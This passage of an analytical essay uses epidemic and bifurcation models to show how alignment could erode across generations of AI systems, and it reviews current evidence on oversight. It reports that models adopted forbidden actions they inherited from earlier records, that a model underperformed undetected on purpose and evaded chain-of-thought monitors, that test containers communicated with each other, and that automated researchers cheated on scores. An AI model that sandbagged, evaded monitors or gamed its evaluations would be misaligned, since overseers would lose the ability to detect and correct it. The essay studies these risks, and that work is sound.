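This is easiest to see in a population of AI systems. Let x now be the share of systems with drifted values. The successor of an aligned system can pick up drifted values from the systems around it, for example by training on data they wrote or by learning from grades they gave. Let a be the spreading advantage, defined so that the successor of an aligned system drifts with probability ax. Aligned systems make up a share 1 − x of the population, so the spread adds ax(1 − x) per generation. Meanwhile, people find a fraction k of the drifted systems and return them to the intended values:

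x(next) = x + ax(1 − x) − kx

With a = 0.2 and x = 0.1, the spread adds 0.018. If k = 0.3, correction removes 0.03, and the share falls to 0.088 and then to 0.078. As before, these numbers are illustrative. Nearly the same spreading term appears if drifted systems leave more successors, for example because they score better on the tests developers use to choose which systems to copy.

Epidemiologists use the same equation for infections that leave no immunity. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) apply the epidemic analogy to AI agents and distinguish inventing an unsafe strategy from adopting one that another agent supplies. They had a Qwen model with weakened refusals begin a forbidden task in each of 20 scenarios, and froze the record just before the harmful action. They then gave this record to other models as the models' own earlier work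 and told them only to continue. Four model configurations carried out forbidden actions in 0–5% of ordinary tasks and in 40–95% of inherited ones. Harmful actions were also 5 to 45 percentage points more common with the inherited record than with a direct request for the same action.

That is evidence for readiness to adopt, which is one ingredient of a; the other is contact. Wu and colleagues checked whether supposedly separate test runs could reach each other. They passed messages between two containers that a widely available coding-agent tool had started with its default settings. A different tool blocked the same attempt by giving each run its own network. So besides raising k, developers can lower a by separating systems. But Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show a self-sustaining outbreak. The experiments also concern sessions of models with fixed weights,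 whereas the equation above follows values through retraining.

### A gradual exchange at k = a

At an equilibrium the spread and the correction cancel. Either x = 0, or a(1 − x) = k, which gives

x = 1 − k/a

The slope of the rule is 1 + a − k at x = 0 and 1 − a + k at x = 1 − k/a. When k is above a, the slope at x = 0 is below 1, so perfect alignment is stable. The other equilibrium is unstable and lies at a negative share, which no population can have. When k is below a, perfect alignment is unstable, and the other equilibrium is positive and stable. At k = a, the two equilibria meet at zero and exchange stability.

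| Correction strength k (a = 0.2) | Slope at x = 0 | Stable drifted share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 0.22 | 0.98 | 0 |
| 0.18 | 1.02 | 0.10 |
| 0.15 | 1.05 | 0.25 |
| 0.10 | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 1.15 | 0.75 |

When k falls below the threshold of 0.2, the stable share of drifted systems rises from zero without a jump, gaining 0.05 for each further cut of 0.01. Restoring the correction reverses the change. If k falls to 0.1 and half of the systems drift, raising it back to 0.22 slowly returns the share to zero.

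In a population where almost every system is aligned, one drifted system produces new drifted systems at a rate of about *a* per generation and stays drifted for 1/*k* generations on average, so it produces *a*/*k* others before people correct it. Epidemiologists call this the basic reproduction number, R₀. An outbreak dies out below the threshold of R₀ = 1 and grows above it. In the simplest version of Wu and colleagues' model, R₀ is the number of sessions that a rogue session passes its work to before someone stops it, multiplied by the chance that a recipient continues the work.

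Growth can be slow even well below the threshold. At k = 0.1, where R₀ is 2, a drifted share of 0.01 takes 41 generations to pass 0.25, half of its eventual value. A share of exactly zero stays there however weak the correction becomes, so a developer who cut k to 0.1 with no drifted systems in the population would see no change until the first one appeared.

### The transcritical normal form

Collecting terms, the change per generation is (a − k)x − ax². With r = a − k and z = ax, the rule becomes

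z(next) = z + rz − z²

This is the normal form of the transcritical bifurcation. Its equilibria, z = 0 and z = r, cross at r = 0. The change of units is exact here, whereas the fold's normal form came from an approximation near the threshold.

The lecture notes *One Dimensional Dynamical Systems* list the conditions under which any smooth model behaves this way near a threshold. The slope of F(x; k) must reach 1 at the fixed point, and the graph must bend there, as in a fold. Changing k must also change the graph's slope at that point without changing its height. The population model meets this last condition at x = 0 because k multiplies x.

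Recovery also slows differently near this threshold than near a fold. A small outbreak shrinks by a fraction k − a per generation, which is 10% at k = 0.3 and 1% at k = 0.21. This recovery rate is proportional to the distance from the threshold, whereas near a fold it is proportional to the square root of that distance. *RG Flows and Dynamical Systems* (2021), which applies bifurcation theory to quantum field theory, suggests using this difference to tell which bifurcation is coming.

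### When many cases overload correction

So far people correct the same fraction of drifted systems however many there are. That is unlikely if each case takes work. Suppose reviewers divide their time between searching for drifted systems and dealing with those they find. The more cases they have to deal with, the less time they have to search. The number they correct is then

kx/(1 + wx)

where w measures the overload. With w = 4, dealing with cases takes up half of the reviewers' time when a quarter of the systems have drifted, so each drifted system is half as likely to be found. Halving the number of reviewers halves k and leaves w unchanged. At large x the total correction levels off towards k/w instead of falling, as it does in the weakening-grip model.

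Several recent papers discuss overloaded review of AI systems. According to *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026), when decisions need approval faster than people can properly verify them, each decision gets less attention, and when the gap is large, approval becomes a formality. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that reviewers facing constant approval requests may begin to approve by reflex and may eventually lose the skills oversight requires. It warns that this can happen unnoticed, long before any specific failure. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) recommends limiting how much material enters review.

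These accounts are about the total volume of work, most of which may come from aligned systems. A larger volume lowers k at every value of x, which on its own leads to the gradual loss described above. The overload w instead arises when drifted systems use up the reviewers' time, for instance because every discovery starts a long investigation. The two effects can occur together, but evidence that reviewers are overworked is not by itself evidence for w.

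The rule with overload is

x(next) = x + ax(1 − x) − kx/(1 + wx)

Perfect alignment is still an equilibrium, and it still loses stability at k = a, because 1 + wx is close to 1 when few systems have drifted. Any other equilibrium must satisfy

k = a(1 − x)(1 + wx)

Without overload, the required k falls steadily as x rises. With overload, a rise in x has two opposing effects. It slows the spread, because each drifted system has fewer aligned systems to influence, but it also makes each drifted system less likely to be corrected. For small x, k ≈ a + a(w − 1)x. If w is below 1, the first effect is stronger, and the branch of equilibria leads towards smaller k, as it does without overload. If w is above 1, the second effect is stronger, and the branch bends backwards, towards values of k above a.

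The expression a(1 − x)(1 + wx) reaches its maximum at x = (w − 1)/(2w), where

k = a(1 + w)²/(4w)

With a = 0.2 and w = 4, there are two equilibria above zero when k is between 0.2 and 0.3125. The lower one is unstable, and the upper one is stable. They meet at x = 0.375 when k reaches 0.3125.

| Correction strength k (a = 0.2) | Stable share, w = 0 | Unstable equilibrium, w = 4 | Drifted equilibrium, w = 4 |
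|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0 | none | none |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| 0.21 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.73 |
| 0.18 | 0.10 | none | 0.78 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | none | 0.89 |

Suppose a developer slowly lowers k from 0.35 while drifted systems occasionally appear. With w = 4, these outbreaks die out until k reaches 0.2, where the unstable equilibrium reaches zero and the aligned equilibrium loses its stability. No stable equilibrium remains nearby, so the share of drifted systems rises to 0.75. To bring it back down, the developer has to raise k above 0.3125, about 56% higher than the value at which the aligned equilibrium lost its stability. The weakening-grip model shows the same hysteresis.

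The warning signs differ, however. In the weakening-grip model with independent correction, the equilibrium deviation roughly tripled before the jump. Here it stays at exactly zero until the threshold and then jumps to 0.75, so someone who measured only the long-run share of drifted systems would see no trend beforehand. But as the threshold approaches, the population can recover only from smaller and smaller outbreaks. At k = 0.30 it recovers from any outbreak below 25%, but at k = 0.21 an outbreak of 2% is too large.

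Even when the equilibrium jumps, the system can again take many generations to approach the new one. At k = 0.19, just past the threshold, a drifted share of 0.001 takes more than 300 generations to grow to one half. For most of that time, the share is so small that the reviewers are barely overloaded.

At w = 1 the two effects cancel near zero, and the stable share is √(1 − k/a). The share rises steeply but without a jump as k falls. Lowering k from 0.2 to 0.18 raises it from 0 to 0.32, while the same change raises it to 0.1 when w = 0.

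### Backward bifurcations in epidemics

Epidemiologists call the gradual version a forward bifurcation and the version that bends back a backward bifurcation. In *Backward bifurcation underlies rich dynamics in simple disease models*, Zhang, Yu and Wahl (2015) explain that reducing R₀ below 1 eliminates the disease when the bifurcation is forward. When it is backward, an established disease can persist below 1, and R₀ has to fall below the turning point of the branch to eliminate it. In the AI example, the turning point is at R₀ = 0.2/0.3125 = 0.64.

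Limited treatment is a well-studied cause. According to *Analysis of SIR epidemic models with nonlinear incidence rate and treatment* (Hu, Ma and Ruan, 2012), researchers began to include health system capacity in their models after the 2003 SARS outbreak, when cases in Beijing exceeded what the ordinary system could handle and the government built a hospital for SARS patients alone. Classical models had assumed that treatment was proportional to the number of infected people. *Backward bifurcation of an epidemic model with saturated treatment function* (Zhang and Liu, 2008) instead uses a treatment rate that levels off. Its formula, rI/(1 + lI) for I infected people, has the same form as kx/(1 + wx).

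Zhang and colleagues show why the levelling-off matters by comparing models with and without it. In the model without it, the curve for the rate of new infections bends downwards as cases increase, because the spread saturates. The curve crosses the straight line of recoveries and deaths only once above zero, so there is one infected equilibrium and no backward bifurcation. When they subtract a treatment term that levels off, the resulting curve is S-shaped and can cross the line twice. The lower crossing corresponds to the unstable equilibrium in the AI model, and the upper one to the drifted equilibrium.

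The condition that w be above 1 also has counterparts in epidemic models. *Modelling cholera transmission dynamics in the presence of limited resources* finds a backward bifurcation exactly when the number of hospital beds relative to the population falls below a critical ratio. For one set of values the critical ratio is 0.1676, so a ratio of 0.1 produces a backward bifurcation. *Analysis of an SEIR Epidemic Model with Saturated Incidence* finds a similar critical value for a parameter that measures how far treatment is delayed, and it finds only a forward bifurcation when there is no delay. In these models, overload changes the type of loss only when it passes a definite level.

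Correction can also work at full strength until it reaches a limit. In *Backward bifurcation of an epidemic model with treatment* (2006), Wang made the treatment rate proportional to the number of cases up to a capacity and constant beyond it. Hu and colleagues adopted the same rule. In one of their examples R₀ is about 0.50, yet equilibria with continuing infection exist if the health system can treat no more than 0.059% of the population per day.

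In the AI model, this rule makes the loss begin gradually and end with a jump. Suppose correction removes kx while no more than 10% of systems have drifted, and stays at 0.1k above that. As k falls from 0.2 to 0.18, the stable share of drifted systems rises from 0 to 0.1, as it does without overload. If k falls further, the share jumps to about 0.9, and it drops back only when k exceeds 0.5. A developer who extrapolated from the first part of this decline would have expected a share of 0.15 at k = 0.17.

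Epidemic models with more variables don't always follow the one-dimensional rule. In *Different types of backward bifurcations due to density-dependent treatments*, Song, Du and Lou found that the disease-free equilibrium can attract every starting point even when the bifurcation is backward. In other cases it coexists with a lasting oscillation instead of a second stable equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues likewise found long quiet periods interrupted by short outbreaks. In the AI model, every equilibrium on the upper branch is stable because the model tracks only x. If the number of reviewers also changed in response to past outbreaks, for example, the model would need a second variable, and the upper branch might lose its stability.

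### Imperfect copying

The population model depends on the assumption that a fully aligned population produces no drifted successors. In the MIT lecture notes *Bifurcations*, Rosales (2004) warns against assuming that any quantity is exactly zero unless something about the system keeps it there. A small change to the equations moves the fold without destroying it, but the transcritical bifurcation survives such a change only if something guarantees that one equilibrium exists at every parameter value.

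For many diseases, a new case requires an earlier one, so a population with no cases stays that way. Copying an AI system's weights exactly would likewise introduce no new errors, but a generation involves retraining, which can introduce errors that no earlier system had. Wu and colleagues call the first unsafe strategy in a population an accidental mutation, and point out that rare events become likely with enough opportunities. If each decision has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting such a mutation, 10,000 independent decisions have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

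To see what such errors do, add a small constant m to the normal form:

z(next) = z + m + rz − z²

The equilibria are now

z = [r ± √(r² + 4m)]/2

If m is positive, the expression under the root is always positive, so there is always one stable equilibrium above zero and one unstable equilibrium below it. As r rises, the stable one moves smoothly from just above 0 to just above r, and no bifurcation occurs. If m is negative, there are no equilibria while r lies between −2√(−m) and 2√(−m), and a fold occurs at each end of that gap. *Advanced Differential Equations* (2020) makes the general point that any perturbation of this kind, however small, destroys the transcritical bifurcation, and that its sign determines what replaces it.

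The positive case is the natural one for AI systems without overload. Suppose each aligned system has a probability d of drifting in each generation without any contact. This adds d(1 − x) to the rule, which is the constant push again, but acting only on systems that are still aligned. With d = 0.002, one aligned system in 500 drifts this way per generation.

| Correction strength k (a = 0.2, w = 0) | Stable share without leak | Stable share with d = 0.002 |
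|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.010 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.034 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.095 |
| 0.18 | 0.100 | 0.155 |
| 0.10 | 0.500 | 0.510 |

A leak of 0.2% per generation turns the sharp corner at k = 0.2 into a curve. The leak has little effect far from the old threshold, but at that threshold it keeps 9.5% of the systems drifted.

A negative m would arise if people removed a fixed number of drifted systems per generation, however few there were. If this removal is 0.002 of the population, with no leak and no overload, perfect alignment never loses its stability, because a small enough outbreak always disappears. But below k = 0.16, a drifted equilibrium also exists. At k = 0.1, outbreaks below about 2% die out and larger ones grow to 48%.

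### How a small leak brings the jump forward

With overload, an ordinary positive leak produces a fold. For small x and for k near a, the change per generation is approximately

d − (k − a)x + a(w − 1)x²

When w = 0, the last term is negative and limits the growth that the leak starts. When w is above 1, it is positive and adds to the leak, so only the middle term pulls the share down. An aligned equilibrium exists only if that pull can balance the other two terms at some x, which requires approximately

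k ≥ a + 2√(a(w − 1)d)

For w = 4 and d = 0.002 this gives 0.269. Solving the full equation gives 0.272, compared with 0.2 for perfect copying. The aligned equilibrium is now above zero and rises from 0.011 at k = 0.4 to 0.025 at k = 0.3 and 0.064 at k = 0.272, where it merges with the unstable equilibrium. The share then jumps to 0.61 and returns to the aligned equilibrium only if k rises above 0.321.

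A leak that affects one aligned system in 500 raises the correction needed to prevent the loss by 36%. The effect is this large because it depends on the square root of d. The gradual version is just as sensitive. At k = a the pull on small outbreaks is zero, and without overload only the term −ax² opposes the leak, so the share settles near √(d/a).

| Leak d | Stable share at k = 0.2, w = 0 | k at which alignment is lost, w = 4 |
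|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.200 |
| 0.00002 | 0.010 | 0.207 |
| 0.0002 | 0.031 | 0.222 |
| 0.002 | 0.095 | 0.272 |

Making the leak ten times smaller reduces its effect by a factor of only about three. A developer who improved the copying process a hundredfold, from d = 0.002 to d = 0.00002, would still need to keep k about 3.5% above the ideal threshold.

Engineers have long known of such sensitivity in thin-walled cylinders under load. *Cylinder Buckling* explains that a perfect cylinder would buckle at a critical load where its symmetric shape loses stability. Small imperfections generally replace that bifurcation with a turning point at a strictly lower load. The perfect cylinder's bifurcation is a different type, a pitchfork, but its branch also bends backwards. An engineer who relied on the perfect cylinder's critical load would overestimate the strength of a real one, just as a developer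 who relied on k = a would underestimate how much correction is needed.

A larger leak can also remove the jump. With w = 4, the two folds disappear once d exceeds about 0.0101, and the share of drifted systems then rises continuously as k falls. But a larger leak also leaves more systems drifted at every correction strength, so removing the jump is not a good reason to copy less carefully.

The leak per system, d, is what matters, and it stays the same as the population grows. *Epidemic Thresholds with External Agents* (2013) studies infection from outside a network and finds that if contagion inside the network is weak enough, a constant total amount of outside infection leaves the time to extinction essentially unchanged. But if every aligned system can drift by itself, the total grows with the number of systems. With d = 0.002, a population of 1,000 aligned systems produces two new drifted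 systems per generation, and a population of 100,000 produces 200.

A developer would therefore need to know d quite precisely to know where the threshold is, and small safety tests can't measure it that precisely. The best result that Wu and colleagues' design allows for any one model on ordinary work is 20 tasks without harm. At the usual 95% confidence level, that result is compatible with a true rate of harm as high as 14%. If the true rate were 0.002, a test would need about 1,500 independent tasks to have a 95% chance of catching even one failure.

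## Which assumptions about correction make the loss sudden

The weakening-grip model and the overloaded population both jump because a rise in deviation weakens correction more than it weakens whatever produces the deviation.

Let p(x) be the push per unit of deviation x, and let c(x) be the fraction of the deviation that correction removes in one generation. At an equilibrium, p and c are equal. If the deviation then rises a little and c falls by less than p, correction exceeds the push and the deviation comes back down. If c falls by more than p, the deviation keeps rising, so the equilibrium is unstable. When no equilibrium is unstable at any correction strength k, each k has at most one equilibrium, which moves continuously as k changes. A jump therefore needs a range of deviations over which c falls faster than p.

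For a constant push, p(x) = d/x, which falls by about 1% when the deviation rises by 1%. For the loss to be sudden, the same rise must cut the fraction removed by more than 1%. In the baseline, the rise doesn't change that fraction. In the weakening-grip model without independent correction, it cuts the fraction by 0.4% at x = 0.5, 1% at x = 1 and 1.6% at x = 2, so the fold lies at x = 1. In the population model, p(x) = a(1 − x), which hardly falls while few systems have drifted. A gentler weakening is therefore enough, with an overload w above 1.

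### Correction that weakens too slowly

Suppose total correction levels off, as it would with a fixed team of reviewers, and removes kx/(1 + x) from a deviation x in each generation. A 1% rise in deviation then always cuts the fraction removed by less than 1%. With a push of d = 0.1 and independent correction of e = 0.01, the deviation settles at 0.84 for k = 0.2, at 2.7 for k = 0.1 and at 5.7 for k = 0.05. The loss is severe but continuous, and restoring k reverses it.

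This kind of levelling-off did produce a jump in the population model, because drift in that model spreads from system to system. Predicting how alignment would be lost under an overloaded review team therefore requires knowing whether each generation acquires its errors separately or picks them up from other systems.

### How much independent correction removes the jump

Independent correction removes the same fraction e at every deviation, so it limits how fast the total fraction can fall. With e = 0.01 the weakening-grip model had two folds. To find where they disappear, start from its equilibrium condition:

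k = (d − ex)(1 + x²)/x

The folds are the turning points of k, so setting the slope of the right side to zero gives

e = d(x² − 1)/(2x³)

The right side is zero at x = 1, rises to a maximum of d/(3√3) at x = √3 (about 1.73), and then declines towards zero. If e is below this maximum, the equation has two solutions above x = 1 and the model has two folds. If e is above it, there are no folds, and the model has a single equilibrium for every k. For d = 0.1, the threshold is e ≈ 0.0192, where the two folds meet at k ≈ 0.154, exactly eight times e.

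The next table follows a developer who starts with strong correction and lowers k slowly.

| Correction strength k (d = 0.1) | Deviation, e = 0.01 | Deviation, e = 0.02 | Deviation, e = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| 0.16 | 8.04 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 0.15 | 8.20 | 2.00 | 0.86 |
| 0.10 | 8.89 | 3.76 | 2.00 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 3.33 |

With e = 0.03 the path is smooth, although it steepens near k = 0.12, where cutting k by 0.01 adds nearly 0.3 to the deviation. With e = 0.02, just above the dividing line, cutting k from 0.16 to 0.15 doubles the deviation. A developer with imperfect measurements could easily mistake this for a jump. But raising k back to 0.16 would return the deviation to 1, whereas with e = 0.01 it would leave the deviation at 8.04.

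The dividing line can also be stated in terms of d/e, the deviation that independent correction would maintain if human-directed correction stopped altogether. The jump disappears when d/e is below 3√3, about 5.2. If x = 1 again means that a system breaks its specification in 10% of test situations, there is no jump if independent checks could by themselves keep the failure rate below 52%. To find out whether a set of checks meets this standard, a developer would have to try them on badly drifted systems, probably ones built for the purpose.

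The standard also depends on how steeply correction loses its grip. Replace x² in the fraction k/(1 + x²) with xⁿ, where a larger n means a more abrupt loss around x = 1. The same calculation gives the dividing line as

e = d × [(n − 1)/(n + 1)]^((n + 1)/n)

For d = 0.1, this is 0.007 at n = 1.5, 0.019 at n = 2 and 0.053 at n = 4. It is zero at n = 1, the case of the fixed review team. A modest error in the assumed shape can therefore change the predicted loss from smooth to sudden, even though it hardly moves the threshold of an existing fold.

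All of this assumes that e stays fixed while k falls. A company that cuts safety spending might cut its fixed test sets along with its reviewers. If e and k shrink in proportion, the jump disappears only when e is at least an eighth of k. Even then, the deviation grows without limit as both approach zero.

### When oversight takes time to adjust

The weakening-grip model assumes that correction loses effectiveness the moment the deviation rises. In practice reviewers keep their skills for a while, and AI assistants trained under better conditions remain in use. Let q be the quality of oversight, between 0 and 1, and let it move towards 1/(1 + x²) at a rate r. In continuous time, the rates of change are

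dx/dt = d − ex − kqx

dq/dt = r[1/(1 + x²) − q]

Neither quantity changes at an equilibrium, so q must equal 1/(1 + x²) there. Substituting this into the equation for x gives back the one-variable model, so the two models have the same equilibria.

Their stability is also the same. Near an equilibrium, a small disturbance is a mixture of two parts, each of which fades or grows at its own rate. The two rates of fading add up to e + kq + r, which is always positive. Multiplied together, they equal

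r[e + k(1 − x²)/(1 + x²)²]

The expression in brackets is the rate at which total correction rises with x in the one-variable model. When it is positive, both parts fade and the equilibrium is stable, but when it is negative, one part grows. Since r only multiplies the bracket, changing r can't create or remove a fold. The delay doesn't cause oscillations around the equilibrium, because both rates are real numbers.

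The delay slows recovery. At the aligned equilibrium for k = 0.2 and e = 0.01, a small disturbance shrinks by about 6% per generation if q adjusts at once. With r = 0.1, the slower-decaying part of the disturbance shrinks by only 2.7% per generation.

It also changes where the chain ends up after a large disturbance, because the edge of the basin is now a curve in x and q. Suppose a botched generation raises the deviation from 0.68 to 3. In the one-variable model, this is past the unstable equilibrium at 2, so the deviation keeps growing. With r = 0.1, oversight is still good at that point, so the deviation falls below 2 within five generations and then returns to 0.68.

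The same lag makes it harder for a developer to recover. After a long stay at the drifted equilibrium, q is only about 0.02. If the developer restarts from an older system with x = 1.5, the one-variable model predicts recovery. But with r = 0.1, the deviation passes 2 within 15 generations, before oversight has recovered, and the chain returns to the drifted equilibrium. A restart at x = 1 succeeds, although the deviation first climbs to 1.5. So a developer who goes back to an older AI system may also have to rebuild the review team that used to check it.

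These results assume that lost quality can return. If it cannot, for example because experienced reviewers have left and nobody has trained others, the loss becomes permanent even in the baseline, though it is not sudden. If the reviewers' effectiveness halves while k is low, restoring k from 0.1 to 0.4 has the effect of restoring it only to 0.2, and the deviation settles at 0.5 instead of 0.25.

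### Many lineages at once

Several companies build AI systems, and each has its own lineage of generations that descend from one another. Lineages differ in their training methods and checks, so they would lose their aligned equilibria at different correction strengths.

A group of 100 separate lineages that follow the weakening-grip model might have thresholds spread evenly between k = 0.15 and k = 0.25. If k falls at the same pace in all of them, one more lineage jumps for each 0.001 drop across that range. The average deviation rises almost smoothly, even though each loss is a jump. Someone who studied only industry-wide averages would conclude that alignment degrades gradually.

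Restoring the earlier correction strength does not reverse the loss. If the lineages differ only in scale, with d and e multiplied by a common factor that varies between lineages, each recovers only at about 1.46 times the correction strength at which it was lost, as in the earlier example with e = 0.01. Half of the lineages are lost when k falls to 0.20, and none of them recovers when k returns to 0.25, where all were once aligned. The first recovers at about 0.29 and the last at about 0.36.

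Now suppose the lineages depend on one another, because companies use each other's models as graders or train on each other's output. Let b be the amount by which a lineage's correction strength would fall if all the others drifted, and assume the fall is proportional to the share that have drifted. Each loss then lowers correction in the remaining lineages by b/100, while the next threshold is 0.001 away. If b is 0.05, the losses come twice as fast and the last lineage is lost at k = 0.20 instead of 0.15, but the average still rises smoothly. If b is above 0.1, each loss sets off the next, and all 100 lineages are lost at k = 0.25.

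The average jumps when the coupling between lineages exceeds the spread of their thresholds. If the thresholds follow a bell curve, a few lineages fall one at a time before the cascade begins near the middle, where the thresholds are closest together. With a standard deviation of 0.02, the cascade requires a coupling of about 0.05.

Real lineages may be much alike even when there are many of them. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) warns that shared weights, data and training processes may make the outputs of AI systems more correlated than those of human researchers. In the model, similar training narrows the spread of thresholds, and similar blind spots make one company's systems less useful for checking another's.

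Companies also copy one another's designs. OpenAI built GPT-6 Astra with looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly. According to Fortune (2026), several AI safety experts feared that other companies would follow and take the technique further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. Such copying would lower k in many lineages at once, whether or not any had drifted, and bring them all closer to their thresholds. It would start a cascade only if the loss of one lineage weakened the others.

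### Current evidence on the grip of correction

Whether any of these jumps could happen depends on how the fraction removed changes as the deviation grows. Toy models in which detectors degrade as systems drift assume that this fraction falls, so they are not evidence that it does. Most of the evidence is about whether correction weakens as AI systems become more capable or take over more of the work. If it does, k falls, but the effects are sudden only if correction also weakens as the deviation grows.

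The clearest sign of weakening comes from OpenAI, whose monitors look for misbehaviour in a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while it reasons. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes got past them on sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as calling the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

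A model instructed to sabotage stands in for one that has drifted badly, so these tests are relevant to how strongly correction acts at large deviations. They don't show how that strength changes between small and large deviations. An instructed model may also behave differently from one that has acquired bad values through training.

OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. Taken at face value, this means x fell while k was also falling. But the number of flags depends on how often a model misbehaves and how much of the misbehaviour the monitors catch, so the count would also have halved if Astra misbehaved as often as Sol and the monitors caught half as much. Astra also did better on OpenAI's other alignment tests, which makes a real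 improvement more likely. OpenAI has also extended its monitoring to all external use of Astra with tools, which should raise k.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human labour. In the United States, for example, about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century. As AI replaces human labour, people lose income and bargaining power, and their deliberate attempts to steer these systems also carry less weight. Competition adds to the pressure, since a company that insists on strict human oversight may fall behind one that doesn't.

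This argument matters most for independent correction. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to think that lawsuits, strikes and elections, which seem independent of AI systems, rely on people's economic importance. If that importance declines as AI systems take over the work, e could fall below the dividing line, and a smooth loss would become a sudden one. Kulveit and colleagues expect a gradual process, but they call the result "effectively irreversible". In one of their mechanisms, firms and workers stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace, which resembles the review team that nobody rebuilds. They describe feedbacks without estimating their strength, so we can't tell from their argument which side of the dividing line society is on.

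The best evidence that correction can remain effective comes from a study published in August 2026. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to build automated researchers. Each group of five automated researchers tried to repair one fault in a smaller model, such as deception or sycophancy. They proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one processor, received scores on several benchmarks and tried again, for up to 48 hours. Across ten faults, the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the original model's scores and perfect ones. These methods also improved results on benchmarks that the automated researchers had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

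Twenty-eight experienced researchers submitted ideas for seven of the faults. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, although the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

One experiment comes close to having one AI generation correct the next. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the somewhat more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit of all ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full training, closed 72%.

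The 65% can't be read directly as a value for k, because the early version had not inherited its faults from a drifted predecessor. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the repairs survive extensive further reinforcement learning. Most importantly, they did not vary the values of the automated researchers. To measure how grip depends on deviation, someone would have to repeat the repairs with researchers that had drifted by different amounts and compare how much of the gap each group closed. The study does contain a hint of the problem, since monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of those 39, the automated researchers resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score.

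The success also depends on having something to measure. Anthropic concluded from earlier work that automated researchers are already practical where outcomes can be scored, and that the main difficulty then becomes designing the right evaluations. Bowkis and colleagues expect trouble with research that is hard to supervise, because training rewards work that looks right to reviewers, so the mistakes that remain are the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three sets of runs at Arcadia Impact. Each run produced a couple of hundred batches of proposed code changes, full of jargon, and researchers who read them often came away with wrong impressions. Correction may therefore be strong for faults with a good benchmark and weak for the rest, as in the two-component version of the baseline.

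Figures on how much research AI systems perform are easier to find than figures on correction, but they don't measure correction. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains that "leads" means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Claude did not work fully autonomously in any of the areas measured.

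Human correction has not necessarily fallen by 26%. If the same people check Claude's work as thoroughly as they once checked each other's, k is unchanged. If Claude leads a task that nobody checked before, k could even rise. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes tracking both the extent of automation and its effects on oversight. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. While code waits for reviewers, development slows but correction stays as strong. Correction weakens if the company shortens the reviews to clear the queue.

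Anthropic's monitoring figures, reported by Mint, are more informative. Automated monitoring flags roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most urgent cases, or one in 2,000, reach a person. Automated systems therefore decide almost everything that human reviewers see. This could create a feedback if the monitors share the faults of the agents they watch, because more drift would then produce fewer warnings. Monitors without those faults would be closer to independent correction.

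Outside evaluators might also provide independent correction. METR, a research organisation, spent 11 weeks studying how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that METR found people remain in control, although Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before. METR could publish its main conclusions, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so others cannot fully check METR's reasoning.

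The table sets out how each assumption affects the equilibrium and whether restoring correction would reverse the loss.

| Assumption about correction | Equilibrium as k falls | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|
| Removes a fixed fraction of the deviation | Rises smoothly | Restoring k reverses it |
| Levels off, with a constant push and some independent correction | Rises smoothly | Restoring k reverses it |
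| Loses its grip as 1/(1 + x²), with e above d/(3√3) | Rises smoothly, steeply in places | Restoring k reverses it |
| Loses its grip as 1/(1 + x²), with e above zero but below d/(3√3) | Jumps to the drifted equilibrium | Needs a higher k than before, or a restart inside the basin |
| Loses its grip as 1/(1 + x²), with e = 0 | Vanishes, and the deviation grows without limit | Needs an ever higher k, or a restart inside the basin |
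| Oversight quality follows the deviation with a delay | Same as without the delay | Same thresholds, but a restart may have to begin closer to alignment |
| Lost oversight quality never returns, in the baseline | Rises smoothly | Restoring k reverses only part of it |
| Drift spreads between systems, with overload w above 1 | Jumps | Needs a higher k than before |
| Many separate lineages, each with its own jump | Average rises almost smoothly | Each lost lineage needs a higher k than before |
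| Lineages whose coupling exceeds the spread of their thresholds | Average jumps | Needs a higher k than before |

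## A model in which human support selects among AI lineages

In the models so far, people correct drifted systems directly, but they can also influence AI systems by choosing which ones to support. Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines might treat people kindly because their existence would depend on ours. Lo and Zhao (2026) work out when natural selection would favor such kindness in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*.

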